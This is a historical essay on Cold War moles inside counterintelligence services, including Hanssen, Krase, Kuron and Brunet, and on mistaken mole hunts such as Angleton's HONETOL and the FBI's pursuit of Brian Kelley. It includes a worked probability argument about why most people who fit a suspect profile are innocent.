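Hanssen knew a good deal about the FBI's search for moles long before he could follow it by computer. Between 1987 and 1989 the FBI reviewed old allegations that the Soviets had penetrated it. The analysts worked in chronological order, concluded that there had been two moles before 1964, and gave up before they reached the losses of the 1980s. According to the usual account, Hanssen supervised them. The Justice Department's Inspector General confirms that he gave the KGB an FBI report on possible penetrations. He also revealed that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a senior American diplomat suspected of helping the KGB.

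Hanssen regularly used his computer at the State Department to search the FBI's case files for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. In the spring of 1999, more than seven years after he had last spied, he came across the FBI's search for an important KGB mole, who was in fact Hanssen himself. FBI staff had mistakenly uploaded many documents from the investigation that were too sensitive for the system. Within a day he learned the name of the chief suspect, a CIA officer.

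He told investigators that he decided to warn the KGB in order to save the CIA officer. He was also deeply in debt and hoped to make about $100,000. He volunteered again that July, offering mostly information he had found in the FBI's files, including the names of several people under investigation for espionage.

Knowing about the hunt probably helped Hanssen in 1991, when he stopped spying, but it hurt him in 1999. After learning from the files that the FBI suspected someone else, he resumed spying, which gave the FBI the chance to catch him in the act. He could not have learned from his searches that a former Russian officer would sell the FBI material from the KGB's own file.

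The searches could also have exposed the spy. An innocent agent might look up his own name out of curiosity, but he would have no reason to look up a footbridge in a Virginia park where the spy had been leaving packages. The FBI's system recorded such searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless the employee had already been accused.

### Steering an inquiry: Joachim Krase

Colonel Joachim Krase was for many years the deputy head of the MAD, West Germany's military counterintelligence service. He worked for the Stasi from 1969 and died in 1988 without being exposed. The MAD learned the truth only after East Germany collapsed, when his former handler began to talk. In *»Stets am Feind!«*, a history of the MAD commissioned by the defence ministry, Hammerich (2019) calls the case the service's greatest defeat.

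Krase was well placed to discredit other people. In 1983 the MAD reported that Günter Kießling, a West German general in a senior NATO post, visited gay bars in Cologne, which officials at the time regarded as a blackmail risk. The defence minister, Manfred Wörner, forced him to retire. Witnesses had confused Kießling with another man, and Wörner had to reinstate him early in 1984. After Krase's exposure, some people suspected that he had encouraged the false case on East Germany's behalf. He had the opportunity, and the scandal badly damaged the MAD, but nobody has proved that he was involved, and careless police work and prejudice are enough to explain the mistake.

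Krase's role in shaping the MAD's account of itself is better documented. In October 1985 the journalist Herbert Kloss asked the service to help with a book for its thirtieth anniversary. Some MAD officers objected, but others hoped for friendly publicity after the Kießling affair, and the head of the service agreed. Krase wrote more than 60 pages on the MAD's history for the book, as well as the part on counterespionage. Kloss was working for the HV A, which wanted to learn about the MAD's methods and embarrass it with stories of its failures. Hammerich assumes that Krase did not know this, and Kloss apparently did not know that Krase was also an East German agent. Kloss never finished the book, but he published a short version as an article in 1987.

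None of this shows that Krase diverted an investigation of himself. The MAD destroyed many old case and personnel files, as the law required, and those files may have held any evidence that he influenced particular inquiries.

### Selling the unit's operations: Klaus Kuron

Kuron's case is known mainly from his trial and the memoirs of the people involved, and this account follows the usual version. He was a BfV officer who ran double agents, people East Germany believed to be its own spies. He was good at the work but had little hope of promotion without a university degree, and he had four sons to educate. In 1981 or 1982 he left a letter at East Germany's mission in Bonn, offering to spy for money. The HV A paid him about 4,000 marks a month, and nearly 700,000 in total.

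For that price the HV A learned which of its agents were really working for the BfV. It could keep dealing with them, give them harmless or misleading information, and see what the West Germans wanted to know. Arresting them all at once would have been simpler but might have revealed the HV A's source.

Horst and Gerlinde Garau were an East German couple who ran errands for the Stasi in West Germany and secretly reported to the BfV. Kuron betrayed them, but the Stasi left them free to avoid exposing him. Then, on 19 August 1985, Kuron's superior, Hansjoachim Tiedge, fled to East Germany. Tiedge also knew about the Garaus, so the Stasi could now arrest them and let the BfV blame Tiedge. Horst Garau died in prison in 1988, and Kuron kept spying until 1990.

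Kuron's spying came to light because East Germany collapsed. In 1990 former HV A officers were bargaining with the West Germans, and he expected one of them to name him. The KGB offered to take him to Moscow, but he decided against it, contacted his own service and confessed in October. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

### Tiedge, Brunet and Kia

Tiedge had worked for the BfV for 19 years and led its group responsible for East German intelligence services. His superiors knew that his wife had died, that he drank heavily and that he was in debt. He took a train across the border. West German officials had no idea where he was until the East German news agency announced it four days later, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an den KGB-Vorsitzenden Tschebrikow zu den Vernehmungen von Tiedge*. Some accounts say that he was already an East German spy, but the better-supported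 version is that he offered his services only when he crossed, which would make him a defector who did enormous damage rather than a mole.

Gilles Brunet served in the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the usual account, he began selling secrets to the KGB in 1968, and the RCMP dismissed him in 1973 for other misconduct. He died in 1984. In 1985, information from the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko pointed to him, but the public did not learn his name until 1993. The RCMP had meanwhile forced out an innocent officer.

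Peyman Kia, one of the two men convicted in Sweden of spying for the GRU, had worked for the Security Service. He began spying in 2011. The service came to suspect it had a mole, and its investigation led to his arrest in September 2021. The service's work includes catching spies, but it is not publicly clear whether he ever helped look for moles.

### Latencies by post

The table compares moles who held counterintelligence posts with moles elsewhere in the same services. The number after each name is the latency in years. For people not discussed earlier, the table uses the commonly cited dates.

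| Service | In counterintelligence | In other posts |
|---|---|---|
| MI6 | Philby 29 | Blake 10 |
| FBI | Hanssen 21, Pitts 9, Miller under 1 | Aragoncillo 5 |
| CIA | Ames 9 | Chin 33, Nicholson 2, Howard 1 |
| BND | Felfe 10 | Gast 22 |
| MI5 | Blunt 27, Bettaney under 1 | |
| BfV | Kuron 9 | |
| MAD | Krase 21 | |
| RCMP security service | Brunet 25 | |
| Swedish Security Service | Kia 10 | |

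The last five services have no second group because they do mostly or only security work. In the first four, the six moles in counterintelligence lasted 13 years on average and the six in other posts lasted 12. Leaving out Philby reverses that order by lowering the counterintelligence average to 10 years. Leaving out Larry Chin instead widens the gap by lowering the other average to eight.

Two of the people in the table were caught within months. Richard Miller, an agent on the FBI's Soviet squad in Los Angeles, became involved with a Soviet émigré in 1984 and was under arrest by October. Michael Bettaney, who worked in MI5's counterespionage branch, pushed secret papers through the letterbox of the KGB's chief officer in London in April 1983. The officer suspected a trap and showed the papers to a colleague, Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for MI6. Police arrested Bettaney that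 September. A list of famous counterintelligence moles would probably omit both men, and leaving them out raises the median latency from 10 years to about 15 for the remaining ten.

Latency is also a poor measure of how well a post protects a mole. Philby ran MI6's anti-Soviet section for only about two of his 29 years undetected, though he held the post during the week when he most needed it. Brunet's 25 years include 20 after he left the RCMP, the last nine of them after his death.

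The sponsor's efforts cannot be separated from the mole's own. A source who can read the other side's counterintelligence files is worth unusual trouble to protect, such as leaving known double agents at liberty for years or giving up real agents, as the KGB did for Heinz Felfe. Moles in less valuable jobs might have lasted longer with the same help. The KGB did not always take such care, and it quickly arrested the people Aldrich Ames betrayed.

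Of the 12 moles in counterintelligence, seven were exposed by people from the sponsor's side or surrendered because they expected to be. One of the seven was Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who began spying for the KGB in New York in 1987. His original Soviet contact later told the FBI about him. A mole can suppress a lead that passes through his own office, but he has much less power over one that another service receives and keeps to itself. MI5 caught Bettaney because MI6 had a source he did not know about, and because a handful of officers investigated him without telling the rest of his section.

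### Outside officers and separate units

Governments have tried to address the problem by bringing outsiders into the unit that hunts moles. After Ames's arrest in 1994, the White House put a senior FBI officer in charge of the CIA's counterespionage group. This probably helped with Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1996 after he had spied for Russia for a little over two years. But no CIA officer had equivalent authority inside the FBI, where Hanssen worked. The FBI did not keep the CIA informed about espionage cases outside the CIA, such as the Pitts case, and the inspector general's office found that this hampered the search for Hanssen.

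In 2003 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI create a permanent unit solely to find out whether the FBI had been penetrated. It also recommended that senior officers from the CIA and other agencies take turns in an operational post in the FBI's counterespionage section. Its follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found that the FBI had carried out each recommendation only in part. The FBI had set up a unit to handle suspected penetrations but refused to limit it to that work, and two other programmes took up much of the unit's time. Security staff who came across a worrying employee could often choose whether to tell the unit. CIA officers were working in other parts of the FBI's counterintelligence division, but the post in the counterespionage section still had no candidate.

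The FBI's argument for placing CIA officers in the operational sections was plausible, because cases first start to go wrong there. The inspector general's office replied that outsiders were also needed later, when investigators might be growing attached to a theory. The search for Hanssen supports the inspector general's point, since the FBI squad had settled on a CIA officer as its suspect and stopped giving other possibilities proper attention.

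A separate unit also has a drawback, because it brings together everything a service knows about its possible moles. If a mole were appointed to it, the mole's sponsor would get all of that knowledge. Hanssen's access to the penetration studies of the 1980s was a small example. Keeping the unit small and bringing in outsiders reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The FBI publishes no figures on the unit's work, so it is unknown whether the new arrangements have found moles sooner. An early test was discouraging. In 2005 Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst, took 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines from the bureau's computers in three and a half months and sent them to politicians there. According to the usual account, the FBI began to look at him because immigration officials found it odd that he had asked about a friend they had detained.

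## The Angleton mole hunt and its effect on later hunts

A unit that gathers every suspicion about a service's own staff can do great damage even if no mole ever joins the unit. James Angleton ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff from 1954 to 1974. For about six years under him, the staff searched the agency's Soviet division for moles. No one has shown that those moles existed. Some CIA officers have since argued that the memory of this search made the agency slow to look for Aldrich Ames.

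Much of the evidence comes from people who took sides. Robarge (2009), the CIA's chief historian, reviewed the books and films about Angleton in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* and found many of them highly partisan. According to The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018), Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, spent six years on a 12-volume history of the counterintelligence staff, and the CIA had never made it public. Royden's *A Fixation on Moles* relied almost entirely on classified studies by officers who had worked with Angleton or in Soviet operations.

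### Golitsyn's leads

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in December 1961. At first he described only one penetration of the CIA, an agent called "Sasha" whose surname began with K. He was right about Sasha, who was Igor Orlov, formerly Alexander Kopatzky, and had worked for the CIA in Berlin on contract. The CIA had already dismissed Orlov for incompetence because his cases kept failing.

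Golitsyn's later accusations had a weaker basis. In conference proceedings published as *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014), Barry Royden, a former senior CIA counterintelligence officer, explained how they arose. Angleton let Golitsyn read the personnel files of the CIA's Soviet specialists, and Golitsyn then said there could be as many as six moles in the Soviet division. He picked these people out by comparing their careers with his ideas of how the KGB worked, and had not heard of them while he was in the KGB. The FBI investigated these leads and eventually cleared the suspects.

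Angleton had some reason to believe Golitsyn. During the Second World War he had seen the British take control of German agents and use them to send false information to Berlin. Around 1950 the Soviet and Polish services had fooled the CIA into supporting a Polish resistance movement that those services controlled. He had also been friends with Kim Philby, often having lunch with him in Washington, and Philby's treachery probably made him more suspicious. In 1961 the West learned that George Blake and Heinz Felfe were Soviet agents. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the KGB had penetrated the CIA too, but Angleton had no source except Golitsyn to guide the search.

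### Yuri Nosenko and the "monster plot"

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected early in 1964. He said the KGB had taken no interest in Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union for more than two years before he shot President Kennedy. Many people found this hard to believe, and Nosenko had exaggerated parts of his story. Angleton and the leaders of the Soviet division suspected that the KGB had sent him to clear it of involvement in the assassination and to discredit Golitsyn.

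According to the usual account, the CIA held Nosenko captive for more than three years. At the conference, the journalist Ronald Kessler blamed Angleton for this, but Edward Epstein, a journalist who had interviewed Angleton many times, said the Soviet division had given the order.

Golitsyn and Angleton believed that the KGB was running a vast deception against the West. They thought its false defectors and double agents supplied misleading information, and its moles reported whether the Americans believed it, so the KGB could adjust the story. Critics in the CIA called this theory the "monster plot". Nosenko had never heard of such an operation, and Golitsyn took that as a sign that Nosenko was a fake. Later defectors also knew nothing about it and said that Nosenko was genuine. Golitsyn concluded that the KGB had sent them too.

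Royden pointed out that a mid-level officer like Nosenko would almost certainly not have known about so secret an operation, even if it existed, so his denial was very weak evidence either way. Counting a denial as evidence for the plot would also require counting a confirmation as evidence against it, which nobody would do. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the plot exists, and expects nine out of ten defectors to deny knowing about it. If a denial raises the estimate to 55 percent, a confirmation must lower it to 5 percent, because the two results, weighted by how often they occur, have to average 50. In practice, Golitsyn and Angleton could count a defector's testimony in favour of the plot whether he confirmed it or denied knowing about it.

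The KGB made a similar mistake. In 1943 one of its analysts, Elena Modrzhinskaya, decided that Philby was really working for the British, and her superiors told their London office that all five Cambridge spies were under British control. According to the usual account, she was suspicious partly because the spies had not named any British agents in the Soviet Union, but Britain had hardly any there.

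In 1968 the CIA reviewed Nosenko's case again, concluded that it could not show he was a false defector, and hired him to teach counterintelligence. Robarge thinks Nosenko was probably genuine but finds fault with both investigations. Investigators in the first presumed he was guilty, and by the time of the second, Nosenko knew what he was supposed to say. Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's first CIA handler, never accepted the 1968 conclusion. He told the conference that a former KGB general had described being invited to help run the Nosenko operation. Royden replied that former KGB officers in Moscow had not proved honest about their work against the United States.

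### The officers under suspicion

The CIA's mole hunt, code-named HONETOL, began in 1964, was most active that year and the next, and petered out around 1970. The FBI took part at first but soon withdrew because it did not believe Golitsyn.

The number of suspects depends on who counts as one. An internal CIA history describes investigations of numerous employees, "five in particular". The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* gives the number closely investigated as 14, and Robarge told the conference that most estimates of the main group fall between 12 and 16. David Wise, a journalist who interviewed many of the suspects, thought the search had damaged dozens of careers. That figure is plausible because investigators also looked at people who had worked with the main suspects, and the CIA kept officers away from sensitive work while it investigated them. The search identified no moles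 on the CIA's staff.

Peter Karlow, who had designed spy equipment during the war, came under suspicion largely because his name began with K. The CIA forced him out in 1963, before HONETOL formally began, and he spent 26 years trying to clear his name. Richard Kovich, a promising Soviet specialist who had spoken Serbian since childhood, kept his job, but his career stalled, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*. Paul Garbler, who had been the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, was connected to the case because he had supervised Orlov in Berlin. Wise said that investigators suspected Orlov had recruited Garbler, and that the CIA sent him to Trinidad.

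Congress passed a law in 1981 that allowed the CIA to compensate Kovich and Garbler. A second law did the same for Karlow, who received $500,000.

Suspicion also fell on people who had agreed with Angleton about Nosenko. David Murphy had run the Soviet division while it held Nosenko. After Murphy became the CIA's station chief in Paris, Angleton told the head of French intelligence that Murphy was a Soviet agent. According to the historian John Prados, the search even threatened Bagley's career.

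Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's own staff, had accepted his theories but eventually came to believe he was either a fraud or a KGB agent, as Cram relates in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). According to the usual account, Petty reasoned that a mole as damaging as the one Golitsyn described would have to be senior, and that Angleton had the access and a record of harming operations against Moscow. Petty presented his study in 1974, but the officers who reviewed it found no proof. Even Kessler, one of Angleton's fiercest critics, did not believe Petty's theory.

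In 1959 the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, warned that the other work of Angleton's staff would suffer badly if people learned that it was investigating fellow employees. He wrote that the Office of Security should be the only unit known to do this. The survey he was introducing recommended moving the investigations to that office, but Angleton's staff kept them.

### Operations against the Soviet Union

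William Colby, the CIA director who dismissed Angleton, told his son that the agency's Soviet operations were "frozen solid" by the 1970s. Bagley called this pure invention. The truth is probably in between. Burton Gerber, who worked on Eastern Europe at the time, told the conference that Soviet operations were paralysed but that nobody seriously questioned the East European ones. Robarge had seen internal records showing that Soviet operations slowed but did not stop, and picked up after the division reorganized in the late 1960s.

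Prados said that the CIA developed no significant Soviet sources between 1960 and 1975, but at least ten in the following decade. His first figure is too low, since Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, began working for the CIA and MI6 in 1961. The later increase fits the complaint that Angleton's staff had discouraged recruitment, though it may also have had other causes.

The staff may also have turned away a genuine volunteer. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer, tried to defect in Finland, and Kovich persuaded him to stay in his job and supply information. According to *Spy Swap*, Angleton distrusted Loginov and arranged for the South African authorities to arrest him in 1967. Bagley disputed this account and said the CIA rejected no Soviet defectors in Angleton's time.

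Distrusting Soviet sources also made real moles harder to find, since people on the sponsor's side often expose them. When George Kalaris took over from Angleton, he found that the staff had almost no expertise on the Soviet Union and nobody who knew Russian. The staff had not told the CIA's regional divisions about leads from an FBI source who had supplied many GRU documents. It therefore withheld information about actual Soviet spying while it looked for moles whom Golitsyn had inferred from personnel files.

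### The case for Angleton

Soviet intelligence was trying to place agents in the CIA, but Robarge knows of no Soviet penetration in Angleton's time except Sasha. He questions how much credit Angleton deserves for that. Bagley said there had been at least two moles in the CIA in those years, with circumstantial evidence of two more, but his information came partly from former KGB officers. If he was right, the danger was real, but Angleton's staff failed to find the moles. The staff also missed Larry Chin, who worked for China throughout Angleton's twenty years in charge. Robarge criticizes the staff for concentrating on the KGB and largely ignoring China, Cuba and East Germany.

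Angleton's defenders make a stronger case when they criticize his successors. Bagley thought the new staff trusted sources too readily, and cited the CIA's agents in Cuba, who all turned out to be under Cuban control. Epstein said the CIA had kept passing on reports from Soviet sources in the 1980s and early 1990s even after it learned that the KGB probably controlled them. Royden accepted that the KGB had fed the CIA some false information but saw no evidence of a massive deception. Robarge added that around 1985, about 40 Americans were working for hostile services, and the authorities had uncovered only about a dozen.

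Angleton was right about the general danger, and his successors probably underestimated it. But this doesn't justify how he chose suspects. Golitsyn's information about Sasha came from his work in the KGB and could be checked against Orlov's career. Golitsyn's later accusations rested on a theory that Angleton refused to let evidence disprove.

### Whether the hunt slowed the search for Ames

Colby dismissed Angleton in December 1974, after The New York Times exposed the CIA's spying on Americans. The new managers wanted to avoid another Angleton, so they spread counterintelligence work among the divisions and filled the staff with officers on temporary assignments. According to Robarge, ambitious people stayed away, and the staff became a place to send employees nobody else wanted.

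The CIA Inspector General concluded in 1994 that counterintelligence had "not recovered its legitimacy since the excesses of James Angleton". The same report called the "Angleton Syndrome" a canard that people used to play down counterintelligence. Some officers may therefore have used Angleton as an excuse to neglect work they already disliked. The Senate committee that investigated the Ames case also considered CIA counterintelligence weak by 1985. Charles Battaglia, who had worked for the committee, told the conference that its staff thought counterintelligence had become less effective after Angleton left, and gave Ames as an example.

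These judgments support the claim that counterintelligence had low standing in the CIA. They are weaker evidence that anyone hesitated to pursue Ames because of Angleton. The inspector general's summary does not link any particular decision in the search to Angleton. The CIA began considering the possibility of a mole in late 1985 and never dropped it. Much of the delay had other causes, including Edward Lee Howard's betrayal, the KGB's false explanations, inattentive managers and a team that was too small.

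The reaction against Angleton may have contributed to the shortage of investigators, so the two causes are not entirely separate. But the CIA's leaders had eleven years between his dismissal and the first losses, enough time to rebuild counterintelligence if they had wanted to. The joint unit formed in 1991 had the same history behind it, yet it was fairly sure of Ames within about eighteen months.

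The FBI had no Angleton and no HONETOL, yet it hardly looked for a mole among its own staff after its losses in 1986, and it took much longer to find Hanssen than the CIA took to find Ames. An agency can evidently be reluctant to suspect its own staff without having been through a disastrous mole hunt, so Angleton's legacy was probably only a modest cause of the CIA's delay.

The mole hunt's legacy may have mattered more before Ames started spying. In 1983, despite his poor record, he became head of the Soviet division's counterintelligence branch. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, his work there included judging whether Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had betrayed them. In that job he learned the names he sold in June 1985. If counterintelligence had been a more respected career, he would probably have faced stronger competition for the post, though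 he might still have got it through his contacts in the division.

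## Wrong suspects and the reluctance to suspect colleagues

During its search for the mole who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, the FBI pursued Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, and failed to open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee. These mistakes reinforced each other. The FBI saw little reason to look at its own staff because it already had a suspect at the CIA, and its trust in that staff meant it had to find suspects elsewhere.

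### Brian Kelley

Kelley specialized in Soviet "illegals", spies who live abroad under false identities without diplomatic protection. According to The Washington Times (2011), he worked out one of Moscow's methods of communicating with them, which led investigators to the diplomat Felix Bloch. Then somebody warned Moscow, and the case against Bloch collapsed.

After arresting Aldrich Ames in 1994, the FBI looked for a second mole and asked who could have given away the Bloch case. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known of it, and that the investigators "eliminated everybody but me." But people at the FBI had also known, including Hanssen, who had leaked it. Today I Found Out's *Spy Hunt*, a popular account, describes a matrix of clues that the FBI used to cut a list of 100 suspects to seven and then to Kelley. Narrowing the list could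 not lead the FBI to Hanssen, because he was not on it.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered Kelley an understandable first suspect, given what the FBI knew at the time, but criticized what the FBI did next. Investigators secretly searched his house, tapped his telephones and computers, and watched him around the clock, but found no conclusive evidence. They then invented a case about a defector and told Kelley he had to take a polygraph to work on it. He passed. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators decided he was an "ice man" who could beat the machine.

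Next, an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to Kelley's door and offered him a passport and help leaving the country. Kelley reported the visit the following morning to a senior FBI official, who was secretly in charge of investigating him. Moustakas said the team took this as a sign that Kelley had seen through the trick. As a defence lawyer, Moustakas had reason to make the investigators look foolish, but the inspector general's office also found that they had lost some of their objectivity. They had become convinced of Kelley's guilt partly because they believed an "objective and scientific process" had produced his name.

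As an invented example, suppose the investigators had thought there was a 30 percent chance that Kelley was the mole. Suppose also that 85 percent of innocent officers would pass the polygraph and 95 percent would report the visitor, while half of moles would pass and half would report. The estimate should then have fallen to 20 percent when Kelley passed the polygraph, and to 12 percent when he also reported the visitor. Even if every mole would do both, the estimate should have risen only to 35 percent, because most innocent officers would do both too.

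In February 1999 the FBI asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds, looked at internet pornography or went to strip clubs. These details fitted Hanssen, whom the KGB had paid partly in diamonds. The FBI apparently had good information about the mole but was trying to match it to the wrong man.

That same month Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, urged the bureau to look for a mole among its staff. He had studied the case of Earl Pitts, the FBI agent arrested in 1996, and noticed that Moscow had shown little interest in much of what Pitts could have supplied. Kimmel inferred that Moscow had a better source in the FBI. He was told that the bureau was 99.9 percent sure it had no spy. Pitts had suggested that his debriefers might look at Hanssen.

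In August 1999 interrogators confronted Kelley with a map of a park near his home. The FBI had seen Russian officers in the park, and the interrogators thought the marks on the map showed where he exchanged packages, but it was his jogging map. Hanssen lived even closer to the park. The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* reports that the FBI told Kelley's relatives and colleagues he was a Russian agent, and that the CIA suspended him for 21 months. About eight of the 25 or so investigators believed he was telling the truth.

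The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a major KGB mole, and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. Several senior FBI managers doubted his guilt and expected the prosecutors to refuse, but the FBI expressed no doubt in the report. It had also withheld important weaknesses in the case, so the Justice Department officials who might have corrected the mistake could not judge the evidence properly.

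Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the FBI obtained the KGB file that identified Hanssen. Investigators had offered money in Moscow for information they hoped would convict Kelley. When they played the recording in the file, the voice was clearly not his. According to someone in the room, some of them suggested Kelley had used an intermediary, until a colleague recognized Hanssen. The FBI later cleared Kelley, who returned to the CIA and taught other spy catchers about the mistakes in the case.

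David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA, and that catching Hanssen proved the search had not stopped with Kelley. He had a point, since the offer of money produced the decisive evidence. But the FBI could have made that offer without accusing Kelley, and it already had information suggesting the mole might be one of its own employees. Kimmel's warning came five months before Hanssen resumed spying and two years before his arrest. If the FBI had responded by reviewing its staff's computer searches, it might have prevented Hanssen's last period of espionage.

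### Leslie James Bennett

The security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) rightly thought it had a mole, because its operations against the Soviets kept failing for no apparent reason. But it suspected Leslie James Bennett, the Welsh-born civilian who headed its Soviet counterintelligence work, instead of the actual mole, Gilles Brunet.

Bennett was an outsider among police officers and had a sharp tongue. He usually worked from seven in the morning until seven at night, and his accusers later held even this against him. Cleveland Cram, in his study for the Center for the Study of Intelligence, traces the accusation to Clare Petty, the member of James Angleton's staff who later accused Angleton too. Angleton encouraged the Canadians to consult the defector Anatoliy Golitsyn, which strengthened their suspicions. Cram believed that once the investigation began, the RCMP never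 considered anyone else.

The inquiry lasted two years. In the spring of 1972 five investigators questioned Bennett for five days in an Ottawa hotel, as McIntosh (2004) recounts in *Falsely accused as KGB mole, RCMP spy dies in Australia*. They found no substantial evidence, and he passed his polygraph tests, but the RCMP discharged him on medical grounds that year.

There had been better reasons to question Brunet than Bennett. In 1968, when Brunet was short of money, someone found $960 in new $20 bills in his car's glove compartment, according to The Canadian Press' *Inside the CSIS probe that identified a Canadian mole* (2021). Brunet left the RCMP in 1973, so catching him instead of pursuing Bennett would have shortened his official access by only about a year. It could still have limited the damage, because Canadian investigators later concluded that he had kept helping the KGB through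 his former colleagues. The RCMP began the search that led to him only in August 1982, when it received a tip that the KGB had recruited a member of the RCMP's security service.

Canadian intelligence had established by the mid-1980s that Brunet was the mole, but the government did not publicly clear Bennett until 1993. It then paid him compensation, which McIntosh puts at $100,000 and Cram at $140,000. In a 1977 interview released by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, Bennett said he was the victim of a Soviet smear campaign. The KGB would have benefited from his removal, but the RCMP's own mistakes are enough to explain it.

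### Roger Hollis and Graham Mitchell

In Britain from 1963, a small group of MI5 officers, led first by Arthur Martin and later by Peter Wright, suspected Mitchell, the service's deputy head, and then Hollis, its director general from 1956 to 1965. The case against Mitchell petered out. MI5 investigated Hollis after he retired and concluded that he had not been a Soviet agent.

The public learned of the accusation in 1981 from a book by the journalist Chapman Pincher, whose main source was Wright. In *Security*, a statement to Parliament on the day of publication, Thatcher said that several leads had suggested a fairly senior Soviet agent in British counterintelligence towards the end of the Second World War. Hollis fitted some of them, but every one could also refer to Kim Philby or Anthony Blunt. Once MI5 knew about both men, the leads gave it little reason to suppose there was a third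 agent.

A few officers rejected MI5's conclusion that Hollis had not been an agent, so in 1974 the government asked Lord Trend, a former cabinet secretary, to review the investigation. He spent about a year reading the files and interviewing people, including two who wanted the case reopened. He agreed with MI5, although nobody could prove Hollis's innocence. Pincher wrote that Trend had named Hollis as the most likely suspect, but Thatcher flatly denied that Trend had done so.

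Michał Goleniewski, the Polish officer whose information exposed Heinz Felfe, also argued that Hollis was innocent. MI5 had caught the Soviet agents Goleniewski told it about, and he said a KGB mole at the head of the service would have helped them escape. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the KGB sometimes gave up lesser agents to protect a better one, as it did for Felfe.

The dispute over Hollis has continued. *Retired Spy Claims Cover-Up in British Service* reports that Wright maintained Thatcher had misled Parliament and Hollis had never been cleared. Pincher alleged that senior civil servants had colluded to discredit him. A No.10 Policy Unit note released in 2023 records MI5's view that a new edition of Pincher's book added no weight to the case against Hollis. The Australian writer Paul Monk later revived the accusation, drawing heavily on Pincher, and an institute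 in Washington debated it in 2015. Coldspur's *Roger Hollis in WWII* calls Pincher's account largely spurious.

Nobody has shown that the pursuit of Hollis and Mitchell let a real mole go undetected for longer, though many of Wright's colleagues felt it was distracting MI5 from its main work. A committee that searched for Soviet agents in MI5 and MI6 found none, but several MI6 officers had to resign for reasons nobody ever explained.

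### Why most people who fit a profile are innocent

Investigators often look for employees who fit a profile, such as having unexplained money and unreported foreign contacts. Suppose an agency has 20,000 employees and two of them are moles, roughly the FBI's position in the late 1980s, when Hanssen and Pitts were both spying. An exceptionally good profile might flag 90 percent of moles and only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1.8 moles on average, along with about 200 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty would be 1.8 divided by 201.8, or less than 1 percent.

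The same profile is far more useful on a short access list. The table gives averages, and in its last row the mole is as likely to be on the list as not.

| Group searched | Moles flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of 20,000 with two moles | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Access list of 200 with one mole | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| Access list of 40 with one mole | 0.9 | 0.4 | 70% |
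| Access list of 200 that may omit the mole | 0.45 | 2 | 18% |

Lists of 200 and 40 are realistic, since the investigators in the Ames case worked with lists of 198 and about 40, but the profile is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of innocent people, a flagged person on the list of 200 would have only a 4 percent chance of being guilty. Even someone with a 31 percent chance of being guilty is probably innocent, so a match is a reason to check bank records but not to tell a suspect's daughter that her father is a spy.

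Investigators can draw up a short list of suspects only if the agency recorded who saw each secret, which the FBI often had not done. Good records also make it harder to leave out colleagues, because a complete list includes everyone who saw the secret, whichever agency employs them. In the Kelley case, the list should have included the FBI employees who knew about Bloch.

### Why colleagues seldom report each other

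In 2014, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, published a guide to common mistakes in dealing with insider threats. The first mistake they list is assuming that serious insider problems are "not in my organization". One of their examples is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who kept Sikh bodyguards despite warnings after the army attacked Sikhism's holiest temple in 1984. Two of them killed her that October. But removing every Sikh guard would have punished many loyal people for their religion, which is the opposite danger.

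Trust between individual colleagues can protect a mole just as well. US government rules require people with security clearances to report worrying behaviour by co-workers. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed officials in 20 agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They found that supervisors seldom reported anyone, and co-workers did so even less often.

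People in the focus groups feared that reporting a colleague would harm that person or bring retaliation. They also found the rules vague and could not see how drinking, debt or family trouble related to national security. They insisted they would report a real threat, but one supervisor said of more personal matters, "You don't want to play God."

Even obvious breaches can look innocent when a trusted colleague commits them. Jerry Whitworth, a member of John Walker's spy ring, copied material from a sensitive communications line without permission and took classified papers home. Colleagues saw this but assumed he was trying to keep up with his work. By contrast, a colleague of Jonathan Pollard, the Navy analyst who spied for Israel, reported seeing him carry a package of top-secret papers to a car on a Friday afternoon, and that report led to his arrest.

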